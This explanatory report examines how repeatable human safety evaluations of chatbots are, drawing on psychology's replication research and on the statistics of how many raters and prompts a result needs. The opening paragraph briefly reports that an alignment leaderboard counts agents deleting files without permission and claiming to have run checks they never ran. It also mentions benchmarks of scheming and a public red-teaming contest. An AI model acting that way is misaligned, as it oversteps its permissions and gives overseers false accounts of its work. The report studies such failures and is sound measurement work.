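Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index in October 2026. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents, and covers failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that they never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. On the text leaderboard in mid-November, Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth, but OpenAI's best model was 23rd and no model from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, was above 40th. A high position on one leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to position on the other. This doesn't prove that voters undervalue safety, because the two leaderboards involve different tasks.

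Rankings based on records of behaviour instead of votes can also be unstable. Arena's main agent leaderboard combines several signals from users' sessions, and Arena redefined two of them in autumn 2026. One had measured whether a model fixed its mistakes after a user's correction, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The other measured how models handled failed commands, and when Arena revised it, many models changed position even though the models hadn't necessarily changed.

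Other safety leaderboards use people in different roles. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a leaderboard from a month-long public red-teaming contest in which participants made more than 2 million attempts and produced 60,000 policy violations. Because participants supplied the attacks, the ranking depends on who took part, as in other red-team contests.

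*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) ranks 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, scheming and other behaviour. Its scores come from an AI judge that the researchers checked against human judges. The AI judge could agree well with people overall and still favour particular models. Arena found that language models acting as judges chose their own replies 70% more often than people chose those replies.

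Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of a safety leaderboard based on human votes, although a small or private one could easily go unnoticed. The closest evidence so far comes from small studies such as *EMPATH*, in which the two psychologists judged too few of the same comparisons to show whether a second panel would produce the same ranking.

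## What does psychology's replication crisis teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Psychologists have been repeating one another's studies on a large scale since 2011, and many of the findings have not replicated. Their experience is relevant to human safety evaluations because researchers in both fields show people material, collect their judgments and average them. But some of psychology's lessons don't apply, because a typical psychology experiment tests whether one thing affects another, while a typical safety evaluation measures how often a chatbot misbehaves.

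### About half the findings held up

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), a project by 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated only 28 findings, but tested each one on about half of its 15,305 participants, who came from 36 countries and territories. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) repeated 274 claims from 164 papers in psychology and other fields, such as economics and education.

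All three projects counted a repeat as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. A result is usually called significant if p is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. In the table, r is a correlation and d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

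| Project | Positive findings repeated | Successful | Original effect | Effect in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 | 36% | r = 0.403 (mean) | r = 0.197 |
| Klein and colleagues | 28 | 54% | d = 0.60 (median) | d = 0.15 |
| Tyner and colleagues | 274 claims in 164 papers | 55% of claims, 49% of papers | r = 0.25 (median) | r = 0.10 |

If all 97 effects in the first project had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the repeats should have succeeded, but only 35 did. Half of the findings from cognitive psychology, which covers topics such as memory, replicated, compared with a quarter of those from social psychology. Psychology doesn't seem to be unusual, though. In the 2026 project, psychology's success rate was 49%, close to the average for all the fields.

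The replication rate also depends on which studies researchers repeat. *Psychology, replication & beyond* compares four early projects with success rates from 30% to 77%. The project with the highest rate included some findings that other researchers had already replicated.

### One set of repeats, several success rates

The Open Science Collaboration's 36% is the share of repeats that were statistically significant. The replication rate was 39% when the replication teams judged whether the original result had replicated, 47% when success meant that the original effect fell within the repeat's 95% confidence interval, and 68% when it meant that the combined original and repeat data were significant.

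A pair of studies can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose an original study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.40, and a repeat with 200 people finds 0.20. The correlation is statistically significant in the repeat and in the combined data. But the repeat's confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.33, which excludes the original 0.40. The repeat therefore replicates the existence of an effect but not its original size.

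Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for successful replication and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from combining the original and repeat data, which is a lenient test because it counts the original evidence again. The strictest criteria compared effect sizes, and some of these also counted a repeat as a failure if it found a much larger effect.

Buzbas and Devezer (2026) go further in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, arguing that pass-or-fail verdicts can't reliably distinguish a finding that replicates 80% of the time from one that replicates 20% of the time. Repeats always differ in their details, and each version of a study may have its own chance of success. If every repeat uses the same version, more repeats measure that version's success rate precisely but give no more information about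 the other versions. If the rates average 50% across versions, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, an estimate of that average based on one version has a standard error of at least 16 points, even after a million repeats.

This objection to the projects above is weaker than it seems. Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that real laboratories each make their own choices, and in their model of that situation, the average becomes more precise with more repeats. But the repeats don't reveal how much the success rate varies between versions, because each version yields a single yes or no. A safety team that reports only that a result "replicated" leaves out the same information.

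### Why a true finding can fail

Even a perfect repeat of a true finding can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose raters find 52 unsafe replies among 1,000 from one chatbot and 34 among 1,000 from another. The gap is 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.91 points. That is a ratio of 1.98, just above the cut-off of 1.96 for p = 0.05.

Suppose the true gap is exactly 1.8 points and a second laboratory repeats the study in the same way. Its measured gap is as likely to fall below 1.8 as above it, and it again needs a gap of about 1.8 to reach significance, so it will do so only about half the time. Two laboratories running this study would therefore reach different verdicts about half the time, even if neither made a mistake.

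Replications are more likely to succeed when the original evidence is stronger. By the same calculation, the chance of success is about 73% if the original p-value was 0.01 and 91% if it was 0.001. The Open Science Collaboration likewise found that a low original p-value was a better predictor of success than the experience of the original or replication team.

Selective publication makes the problem worse. If only significant results were published, the published gaps in this example would average about 2.5 points, because readers would not see the studies that measured less than 1.8. Repeats that report every result would average 1.8. The effect would seem to shrink by more than a quarter, even though the chatbots and raters were the same.

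### Which causes apply to chatbots?

Half of the original studies in the 2015 project were small, with roughly 54 participants or fewer. The average correlation in the repeats was 0.197, and a study with 54 participants would detect a true correlation of that size only about 30% of the time. Yet 97 of the 100 originals reported a positive result. The comparison is rough because the true effects varied, but the difference is too large to explain without some selection for positive results.

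Safety evaluations often have many chatbot replies but few people to rate them. In Jafari and colleagues' study, three psychiatrists gave 2,880 scores each. Another team would draw three new raters, and having many replies to score would not make those raters typical.

**Selective publication.** Tyner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant, in line with earlier evidence that journals favour positive results. In chatbot safety, the motives are more mixed. A developer would rather publish a low rate of unsafe replies, while a researcher with a new attack would rather publish a high one. Published safety scores could therefore be too good or too bad, depending on who published them. Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena shows that companies can select which results to publish. It's harder to know how often they do so with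 safety results, since an evaluation that stays inside a company leaves no public record.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts per claim independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. Their conclusion matched the original in 74% of the reanalyses, but only 34% got nearly the same effect size (within 0.05 standard deviations), and 2% found the opposite effect. The reanalyses were open and the analysts had no stake in the answer, so the results show how much flexibility researchers have in analysing data, but not how often they abuse that flexibility.

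This cause clearly applies to chatbots. In Ford and colleagues' data, changing only the rule for counting refusals reversed the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing both results can therefore decide which model scores better.

Noisy scores make real differences look smaller, so studies miss them more often. The observed standardised difference is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was 0.27. At that reliability, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations between two chatbots would look like 0.26. With the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings, it would look like 0.36. A second team with less reliable raters could therefore miss a difference that the first team had correctly found.

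### A few prompts standing for all prompts

Psychologists usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but they often treat the words or pictures in their experiments as if no others existed. Herbert Clark made the problem well known among language researchers in 1973, although *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* credits Coleman (1964) with raising it first. Suppose people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. With enough readers, an experimenter can be almost certain of the difference for those 40 words. But a few of the verbs may be unusual, and another 40 words might show no difference.

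Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments like this in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, two common tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that the same mistake extends to tasks and research sites, and that psychologists' broad verbal claims often have little to do with what their statistics tested.

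The mistake is easy to make with chatbots. Suppose two chatbots are equally safe, and each gives an unsafe reply to a quarter of all possible prompts, though not to the same ones. A team picks 12 prompts at random and asks 100 raters to judge each reply. Assume that each chatbot always answers a prompt the same way and that the raters always agree. The two chatbots will fail on different numbers of prompts in about 81% of such studies. Even a one-prompt difference is a gap of about 8 percentage points, which will be highly significant in a test that treats the 1,200 ratings per chatbot as independent. The team will then conclude that one chatbot is safer, although the difference came only from the choice of prompts.

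Repeating this study with the same 12 prompts would give the same false result every time, even with new or additional raters, because the study already measures those prompts perfectly. Repeating it with new prompts would reveal the error.

*The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out that ignoring variation between stimuli is sometimes acceptable. If a regulator requires a chatbot to pass a particular list of prompts, that list is the whole population of interest. The error is to use the result as evidence about untested prompts.

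### False findings or a changed context?

When a replication fails, the original finding may have been a false positive, or the effect may be real but depend on an unrecognised factor that changed, which psychologists call a hidden moderator. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, note that the original researchers often prefer the second explanation. McShane, Tackett and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, argue that psychology studies can never be exact copies of one another, so their effects will vary.

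If differences between places explained the failures, effects should appear at some sites and not at others, but Klein and colleagues mostly didn't find this. Results varied significantly between sites for 11 of their 28 findings, but most of those were among the largest effects. Only one of the effects that averaged close to zero varied significantly. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues looked at 68 effects from 13 multi-site projects, including Many Labs 2, and found no significant variation for 48 of them. *Kinds of Replication* concludes that this is a problem for people who blame the failures on cultural context or experimenters' skill.

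The evidence has gaps. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues calculate that the projects had on average only a 43% chance of detecting small variation, though they would probably have detected medium or large variation. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* finds that Many Labs 2 also had little power to detect differences between cultures, although a reanalysis with other definitions of culture didn't substantially change the conclusion. Comparing sites that run a study at the same time also can't show whether an effect has disappeared everywhere since the original study. Differences between sites are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, but the results don't rule out changes over time.

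Changes to the study itself seem to matter much more. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compared projects that varied only the participants, only the study design or only the analysis. It expresses the variation in effect sizes as a factor H, by which a researcher should multiply a study's standard error to allow for that variation.

| What varied | Estimates | Median H |
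|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 |

An H of 3.36 would turn a margin of error of ±2 points into one of nearly ±7. But the design figures come from just two papers and the analysis figures from three, and Holzmeister and colleagues warn that individual estimates are very uncertain. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, object that the low figure for populations depends on which populations the projects sampled. Groups of students in several countries may resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the public.

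The large figure for design fits Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-3's rank depended heavily on which pair of researchers wrote the rating rules.

### How well the remedies work

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan before collecting or examining the data, so that readers can see what the researchers changed later. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, which removes the journal's reason to prefer positive ones.

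Both ideas make sense, but evidence that they make findings more replicable is harder to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite research on an early form of registered report in parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy. These reports had fewer significant results than ordinary journal articles. This is consistent with registration preventing false positives, but researchers who volunteer to register may also be more careful in other ways. Having fewer positive results also doesn't show that the findings replicate more often.

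For a while, a 2023 paper by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues seemed to provide the missing evidence. Four laboratories tested 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open methods, and reported that 86% of the replication attempts succeeded. The Center for Open Science presented this in *The reforms are working* as evidence that low replicability isn't inevitable. Its executive director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the 2023 paper. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to preregistration, cited the paper as showing that such practices "can drastically increase the replication rate".

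The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), Bak-Coleman and Devezer had shown that the project was preregistered to test whether merely studying an effect makes it decline, not to study replicability. Confirming that hypothesis might have meant revising the laws of nature. The project found no such decline and moved most of those results to a supplement. The retracted paper wrongly described its main analyses of replicability as preregistered.

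The *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) adds that the authors chose measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. They all agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration but disputed the other criticisms. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

Even with full preregistration, the study couldn't have shown that the practices caused the high success rate. Its design was observational, as Bak-Coleman and Devezer argued in an earlier draft quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). A fair test would need similar studies without the practices for comparison. The retraction removes what looked like the best evidence that preregistration works, but it doesn't show that preregistration fails. It also shows that a claim of preregistration is weak evidence until someone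 compares the plan with the paper.

Multi-site studies have a better record, at least for what they are designed to do. When Klein and colleagues tightened their criterion from p < 0.05 to p < 0.0001, the number of successful replications fell only from 15 to 14. With so many participants, few of the results depended on chance. But a multi-site study with one protocol can't show how much the protocol matters. If every site uses the same 12 prompts, they can all reach the same wrong answer.

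### Where the comparison fails

The psychology projects measured effects, which are differences between conditions, while a safety score is an absolute level. Uniformly strict raters shift a chatbot's score, but their strictness cancels out when two conditions are compared. Psychology results vary little between sites, but this is no reason to expect the same of safety scores. The finding is more relevant to comparisons between two chatbots rated by the same people, since those are also differences.

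A measured rate of unsafe replies also has no obvious point at which replication fails. Psychologists can ask whether an effect is distinguishable from zero, but if one laboratory finds 6% unsafe replies and another finds 9%, both have found that the chatbot is sometimes unsafe. Whether the second result confirms the first depends on how large a difference matters to the person using the result.

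The most reassuring safety results are often null results, such as a red team's failure to find any dangerous behaviour. Tyner and colleagues excluded claims of null results from their project, so its 49% success rate doesn't measure how often such claims hold up.

Psychology studies and chatbot evaluations also differ in what changes over time. Psychologists can nearly always recruit more people, but their materials can go out of date. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as an example should use Obama again or the current president. A saved chatbot doesn't change, so a second laboratory can test exactly the same version unless the company has withdrawn it. This is closer to an exact repeat than psychologists can usually get.

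Anyone who can pay the participants can usually repeat a published psychology experiment, even if the original researchers object, but only the developer and the people it invites can test an unreleased chatbot. Psychology's reforms also rely on journals, which can demand a study plan in advance because researchers need to publish. A developer that posts safety results on its own website doesn't need a journal's approval, so somebody else, such as a regulator or a large customer, would have to demand the plan.

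Finally, the psychology projects compared averages, which can hide the failures that matter most in safety work. If one reply in 1,000 starts recommending a lethal dose, and its rating drops from 5 to 1 on a five-point safety scale, the chatbot's average falls by only 0.004. Even a project the size of Many Labs 2 would probably not detect a change that small.

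## How many raters and prompts does a repeatable result need?

A team that can pay for 5,000 ratings could have five people judge 1,000 replies each, or 50 people judge 100 each. The two plans won't give equally repeatable results. The better choice depends on whether the team wants to know how harmful each reply is, how often the chatbot gives unsafe replies, or which of two models is better.

### The reliability of an average

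The formula that predicted how well the news-video ratings would repeat is called the Spearman-Brown formula, after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who each published it in 1910. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.2, three raters give a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. Five raters give 1.0 / 1.8, or 0.56, and sixteen give 3.2 / 4.0, or 0.80. Each figure is also roughly the correlation to expect between the average ratings of two separate panels of that size. The second rater raises reliability by 0.13, but the sixteenth raises it by only 0.01, and it takes 36 raters to reach 0.90.

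Jafari and colleagues, whose psychiatrists had an individual reliability of 0.27, would have needed 11 of them to reach 0.80.

Researchers often average their raters' scores but report only how well individual raters agree. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that this understates the reliability of the data, because people who use the dataset use the averages. They had crowd workers rate the similarity of 353 word pairs in two rounds, with 13 ratings per pair in each. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed with an alpha of 0.574, which would usually be considered mediocre, while the averages of 13 agreed at 0.940, which would be considered excellent. Using just two ratings per pair, the Spearman-Brown formula closely predicted how alpha rose as more ratings were averaged.

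Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both individual and averaged ratings, since the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the finished data. This is sensible because a large panel can produce reliable averages even if the guidelines are confusing.

The formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no labels, which safety studies often use. It also assumes that extra raters come from the same population as the first, so it can't predict how well a panel in Budapest will match one in Kuala Lumpur.

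### The error in a chatbot's overall score

Reliable averages don't protect a chatbot's overall score from a change to a stricter panel. If every rater judges every reply, the variance of the overall score is:

variance = item variance / N + rater variance / K + residual variance / (N × K)

N is the number of prompts, with one reply to each, and K is the number of raters. Item variance measures how much the replies differ in harmfulness, and rater variance measures how much the raters' average scores differ. Residual variance covers everything else, such as disagreements about particular replies and raters' inconsistency. The standard error is the square root of the total. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise divides each source of variation in automated judges' scores by the number of items, prompt wordings or repeats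 that the score averages over.

Adding prompts shrinks the item and residual terms but leaves the rater term unchanged. Suppose the average rater calls 20% of a chatbot's replies unsafe, but raters' rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five raters, the standard error is at least 10 / √5, or 4.5 points, however many prompts the team adds. With 50 raters, the minimum falls to 1.4 points. Two laboratories that each hired five such raters and gave them unlimited prompts would typically get results about 5 points apart.

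The table adds an item variance of 0.05 and a residual variance of 0.10 to this example:

| Raters | Prompts | Total ratings | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 156 | 4,992 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 7.1 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely improves the five-person study, and a huge panel with only ten prompts has more error than either version of that study. For a fixed number of ratings, the error is smallest when the item and rater terms are equal, which happens when the ratio of prompts to raters (N / K) equals the item variance divided by the rater variance. Here, that ratio is five prompts for every rater. A pilot study can estimate both variances.

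Reliable scores in other fields also require enough raters and enough tasks. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the reliability of students' essay scores rose with the number of raters and the number of writing tasks, reaching 0.81 with two human raters and two tasks.

The minimum error of 4.5 points applies to a chatbot's absolute score. If the same five people rate two chatbots, any strictness a rater applies equally to both cancels out when the scores are compared. The only rater error left comes from disagreement about how large the gap between the chatbots is. Five raters may therefore be enough to show which chatbot is safer, but too few to show whether either meets a 5% limit.

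### Resampling real ratings

Few teams know these variances in advance, and few public datasets have enough ratings to estimate them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used three of the larger ones to estimate how many ratings it takes to tell a better model from a worse one. Their simulated models label content as a human rater would, so they resemble automated judges rather than chatbots. Each simulation has four steps:

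1. Draw items and human ratings at random from a real dataset, with repeats allowed, to serve as the reference labels.
2. Draw new ratings of the same items to serve as the better model's output. This model matches the reference about as well as a second human panel would.
3. Draw ratings for the worse model in the same way, then change a fixed share of them at random.
4. Score both models against the reference, and compare the gap with the gaps that appear when the two models' ratings are shuffled together.

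The team ran this 1,000 times for each design, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 100 ratings per item. They then looked for the smallest budget that gave a p-value below 0.05.

Earlier simulations had treated the ratings of each item as independent of all the others, although one person usually rates many items. To see whether this matters, Pandita and colleagues drew the ratings in three ways:

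| Method | What it draws | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole raters | People, keeping each person's ratings of every item | DICES |
| Item by item | Ratings for each item separately, ignoring who gave them | All three |
| Batches | Batches of items, then items and people within each batch | Toxicity |

The study used 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, and all 123 raters judged each one for safety. The toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with the same people judging all 20 comments in a batch. D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

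The item-by-item method makes raters look more interchangeable than they are. A strict rater may influence one item and a different rater the next, so strictness averages out as the number of items grows. In a real study, the same strict rater scores both items. The whole-rater method preserves this, so it should give more realistic estimates of how many raters and prompts a study needs.

The budget needed also depends on how the team scores the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common label matches the reference. The other metrics in the table compare the full spread of labels. Mean absolute error is the average difference in how often each label appears, "wins" counts the items on which one model comes closer to the reference than the other, and KL-divergence is another measure of the distance between two spreads. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget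 when 30% of the worse model's ratings were changed, with ratings per item in brackets.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Wins | KL-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, whole raters | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |
| DICES, item by item | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |
| D3code, item by item | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |
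| Toxicity, item by item | 500 (1) | 500 (9) | 500 (4) | 500 (1) |
| Toxicity, batches | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 2,500 (4) | 2,500 (40) |

On the toxicity data, keeping batches intact raised three of these budgets from 500 to 2,500 ratings. On DICES, keeping each rater's ratings together left the budgets unchanged, partly because the team tried none between 2,500 and 5,000. At 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045, so the same amount of data gave weaker evidence.

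The methods differed more clearly when the worse model had only 20% of its ratings changed. The item-by-item method implied that 25,000 ratings would be enough to detect the difference in accuracy on DICES, but with whole raters, even 50,000 weren't enough. We would expect this from the variance formula, because no design had more than 100 raters, and adding conversations doesn't average out the differences between people. A team that planned its study with the item-by-item method could spend its whole budget and still miss the difference between the models.

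### What the simulated models leave out

Randomly changing 30% of the ratings is unrealistic because it spreads the worse model's mistakes evenly, on average, across conversations on every topic. A real automated judge might handle most conversations well but miss nearly every indirect reference to suicide.

This matters most for the designs with the fewest ratings. A budget of 1,000 ratings, with 100 per conversation, covers only ten conversations. The simulated model's weakness appears in all ten, but a real model that fails only when users mention suicide could look perfect if none of the ten does. The budgets for distance-based metrics are therefore probably too low for real safety work, and the designs behind them have too few conversations.

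A difference of 30% is also large. Two versions of the same product might differ by much less, and several budgets rose steeply when the difference fell to 20%. Even at 30%, the published budgets are minimums that bring the p-value just below 0.05, so a real study of that size would still miss the difference fairly often.

The low toxicity budgets are also doubtful because each comment in that dataset has about five ratings. Drawing from them repeatedly can simulate a bigger panel, but it can't add the opinions of people who never saw the comment. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for toxicity, which suggests that small panels explain part of the pattern. They acknowledge that drawing repeatedly from a small pool is a poor substitute for recruiting more people.

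The study gives good evidence that planners need to account for the same people rating many items. Its budgets are much less useful as targets for a chatbot evaluation because they concern models that assign labels. Showing that one chatbot gives fewer unsafe replies than another could take a quite different number of ratings.

### Why the best split depends on the metric

The same research group had already compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between items and ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated numerical ratings based on seven real datasets. Mean absolute error worked best with many ratings per item, sometimes as many as 100. Even with 1,000 items, detecting the simulated differences took at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total. The "wins" metric benefited more from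 extra items.

The count of wins depends only on which model has the smaller error on each item. Suppose the better model's error on an item is 0.10 and the worse model's is 0.12. If new raters change the first figure to 0.11, the better model still wins that item and the count stays the same. More ratings would therefore make the errors more precise but add little to the count, whereas another item would give the better model another chance to win. Mean absolute error changes whenever either model's error does, so it benefits more from steadier ratings.

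*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". On DICES, a repeatable result required 1,000 ratings when measured by accuracy, which did best with one rating per conversation. Total variation, which measures the distance between two distributions of labels, required only 500 ratings but did best with 80 per conversation. It can't work well with one because a single rating can't show whether 60% or 95% of people would call a conversation unsafe.

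Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend in *Building better AI benchmarks* using more items for accuracy and more raters, often over ten per item, to capture the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the team chooses the right split between items and raters per item.

The newer resampling study, which Korn and Welty co-wrote, supports only part of this. On DICES, accuracy needed 5,000 ratings instead of 1,000, and did best with 40 ratings per conversation instead of one. Resampling whole raters can't explain the change, because the item-by-item method gave the same total and the same number per conversation. A likelier reason is that *Forest vs Tree* generated ratings from a fitted statistical distribution, while the newer study used the actual ratings. Neither study checked its predictions by collecting new data. The 2025 team said this was beyond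 their laboratory's budget.

An accurate result can require many ratings when opinion is divided. If 60% of people would call a conversation unsafe, one rater gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, a panel of three gives it 65% of the time, and a panel of 41 gives it about 90% of the time. Opinion is divided on many of the conversations in DICES, which may be why 40 ratings per conversation worked best.

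Inel and colleagues report that the agreement statistic itself needs from 6 to about 90 raters to stabilize, depending on the task. They link the high figure for product reviews to ambiguous items, but the number of items probably matters more. Six raters were enough for 969 pairs of videos and concepts, while the task with 59 pairs needed 14. The task with only 20 tweets about disasters needed 85 to 95, even though raters agreed on them fairly well.

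### The case for more prompts

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) make the strongest theoretical case for collecting just one label per item. They consider a team that wants to find the more accurate of two classifiers, programs that sort content into two categories. The team can label many items once, or label fewer items several times and take the majority label for each. They prove that if each label is more likely to be right than wrong and the budget is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

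A simplified version of the argument compares one label with three. If each label is right with probability q, the majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers, by a factor of 2q − 1 for single labels:

| | One label per item | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the label is right | 80% | 89.6% |
| Measured gap, as a share of the true gap | 60% | 79.2% |
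| Items for 3,000 labels | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Taking the majority makes the measured gap 1.32 times as large. But having a third as many items makes the random error about √3, or 1.73, times as large, so the error grows more than the gap does. The gap never grows by more than a factor of 1.5, whatever q is. This comparison is only suggestive, and the full proof uses more exact bounds on the chance of error. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

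Their theorem can fail if labelling mistakes favour the worse classifier, for example because that classifier learned from data with the same mistakes. It doesn't apply if the team wants a precise error rate instead of a ranking, or if finding new items is expensive. It also assumes that the correct label is whatever most people in the rater population would say, and that every label comes from a fresh random draw from that population. A study in which the same five people label everything breaks the second assumption.

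*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* reports a similar result from real ratings of translations. Professional translators rated the output of up to 15 translation systems on 181 documents, with three people rating each translation. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. Rating a given number of documents once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document helped even more. For English to German, it roughly doubled the chance that a second study would confirm the first one's significant differences, compared with assigning translations to people at random.

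These translators knew the task well, and the researchers warn that the advice may not suit less experienced raters. The advice also concerns rankings, so it doesn't show how many raters a developer needs to measure an absolute rate of unsafe replies. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites both this study and Dorner and Hardt's in concluding that the best allocation depends on the objective.

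Using more prompts is especially important in safety evaluations because dangerous replies are often rare. A hundred raters could agree perfectly about 50 replies and still miss a danger that appears once in 500. As with red-team attempts that find no failures, only more prompts can rule out rarer failures.

### Many raters with one rating per prompt

The arguments for more raters and for more prompts conflict less than they seem to. A team can use hundreds of raters and still collect only one rating per prompt, if each person rates different prompts. The translation study did this on a small scale by dividing the documents among six or seven people.

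In the earlier example, five people who each rated the same 1,000 replies left a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. If 50 people each rated 20 different replies instead, they would cover the same 1,000 prompts with a fifth of the ratings, and the standard error would be only 1.9 points:

variance = 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.01 / 50 + 0.10 / 1,000 = 0.00035

With the full budget of 5,000 ratings, 250 people could each rate 20 different replies, which would reduce the error to about 0.8 points. Recruiting and training 250 people costs more than doing so for five, particularly if they are psychiatrists, so this design suits crowd workers better than specialists.

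With only one rater per reply, the team also can't measure agreement or tell a strict rater from one who happened to get worse replies. It can't reliably say which individual replies are harmful either, since each verdict depends on one person. Dorner and Hardt suggest first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of raters, and then switching to one label per item for the main study.

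## Which design choices make a safety evaluation repeatable?

About ten choices in the design of a human safety evaluation affect whether another team could repeat it. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, though often on hate speech or reply quality instead of chatbot safety. The case for the others rests on reasoning about how past evaluations went wrong.

| Choice | Main support | Main cost |
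|---|---|---|
| Define the harm and its threshold | Recounts of existing ratings | Someone must defend a value judgment |
| Save prompts and replies | Experiments on wording, reasoning | Keeping dangerous material secure |
| Record model version and settings | Experiment on system prompts | A few minutes |
| Write rules for borderline cases | Randomised experiment on hate speech | Weeks of expert time |
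| Choose the scale | Small experiments with mixed results | A pilot study |
| Recruit and train raters | Comparisons between studies | Pay and time |
| Hide model identity | Experiments on automated judges, reasoning for people | Removing names from replies |
| Repeat some items | Retests | A few per cent more ratings |
| Fix the analysis in advance | Reanalyses, reasoning | Less freedom later |
| Release ratings by rater | Reuse of public data, reasoning | Risk to raters' privacy |

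### Before the rating starts

The definition of harm needs a threshold, because the same ratings can produce very different rates of harm. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. A language model marked the chatbots pass, partial or fail on 22 criteria, including whether they encouraged emotional dependence. When the team added instructions saying that the user was a teenager, fails on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but partial marks rose from 42% to 67%. The instructions therefore cut the unsafe rate by more than two thirds if only fails count as unsafe, but only from 96% to 82% if partial marks count too.

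The definition also has to specify what counts as one failure. Mock and colleagues wrote roughly nine versions of each scenario and counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version. A second team that counted each version separately would get a lower failure rate from the same conversations.

Evaluators should also decide whether to survey raters' own beliefs or have every rater apply one written policy, a distinction drawn in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). Either approach can be repeated, but a second team needs to know which one the first team used. Disagreement between raters is part of the result in a survey, but under a shared policy it means that a rater made a mistake or the policy was unclear.

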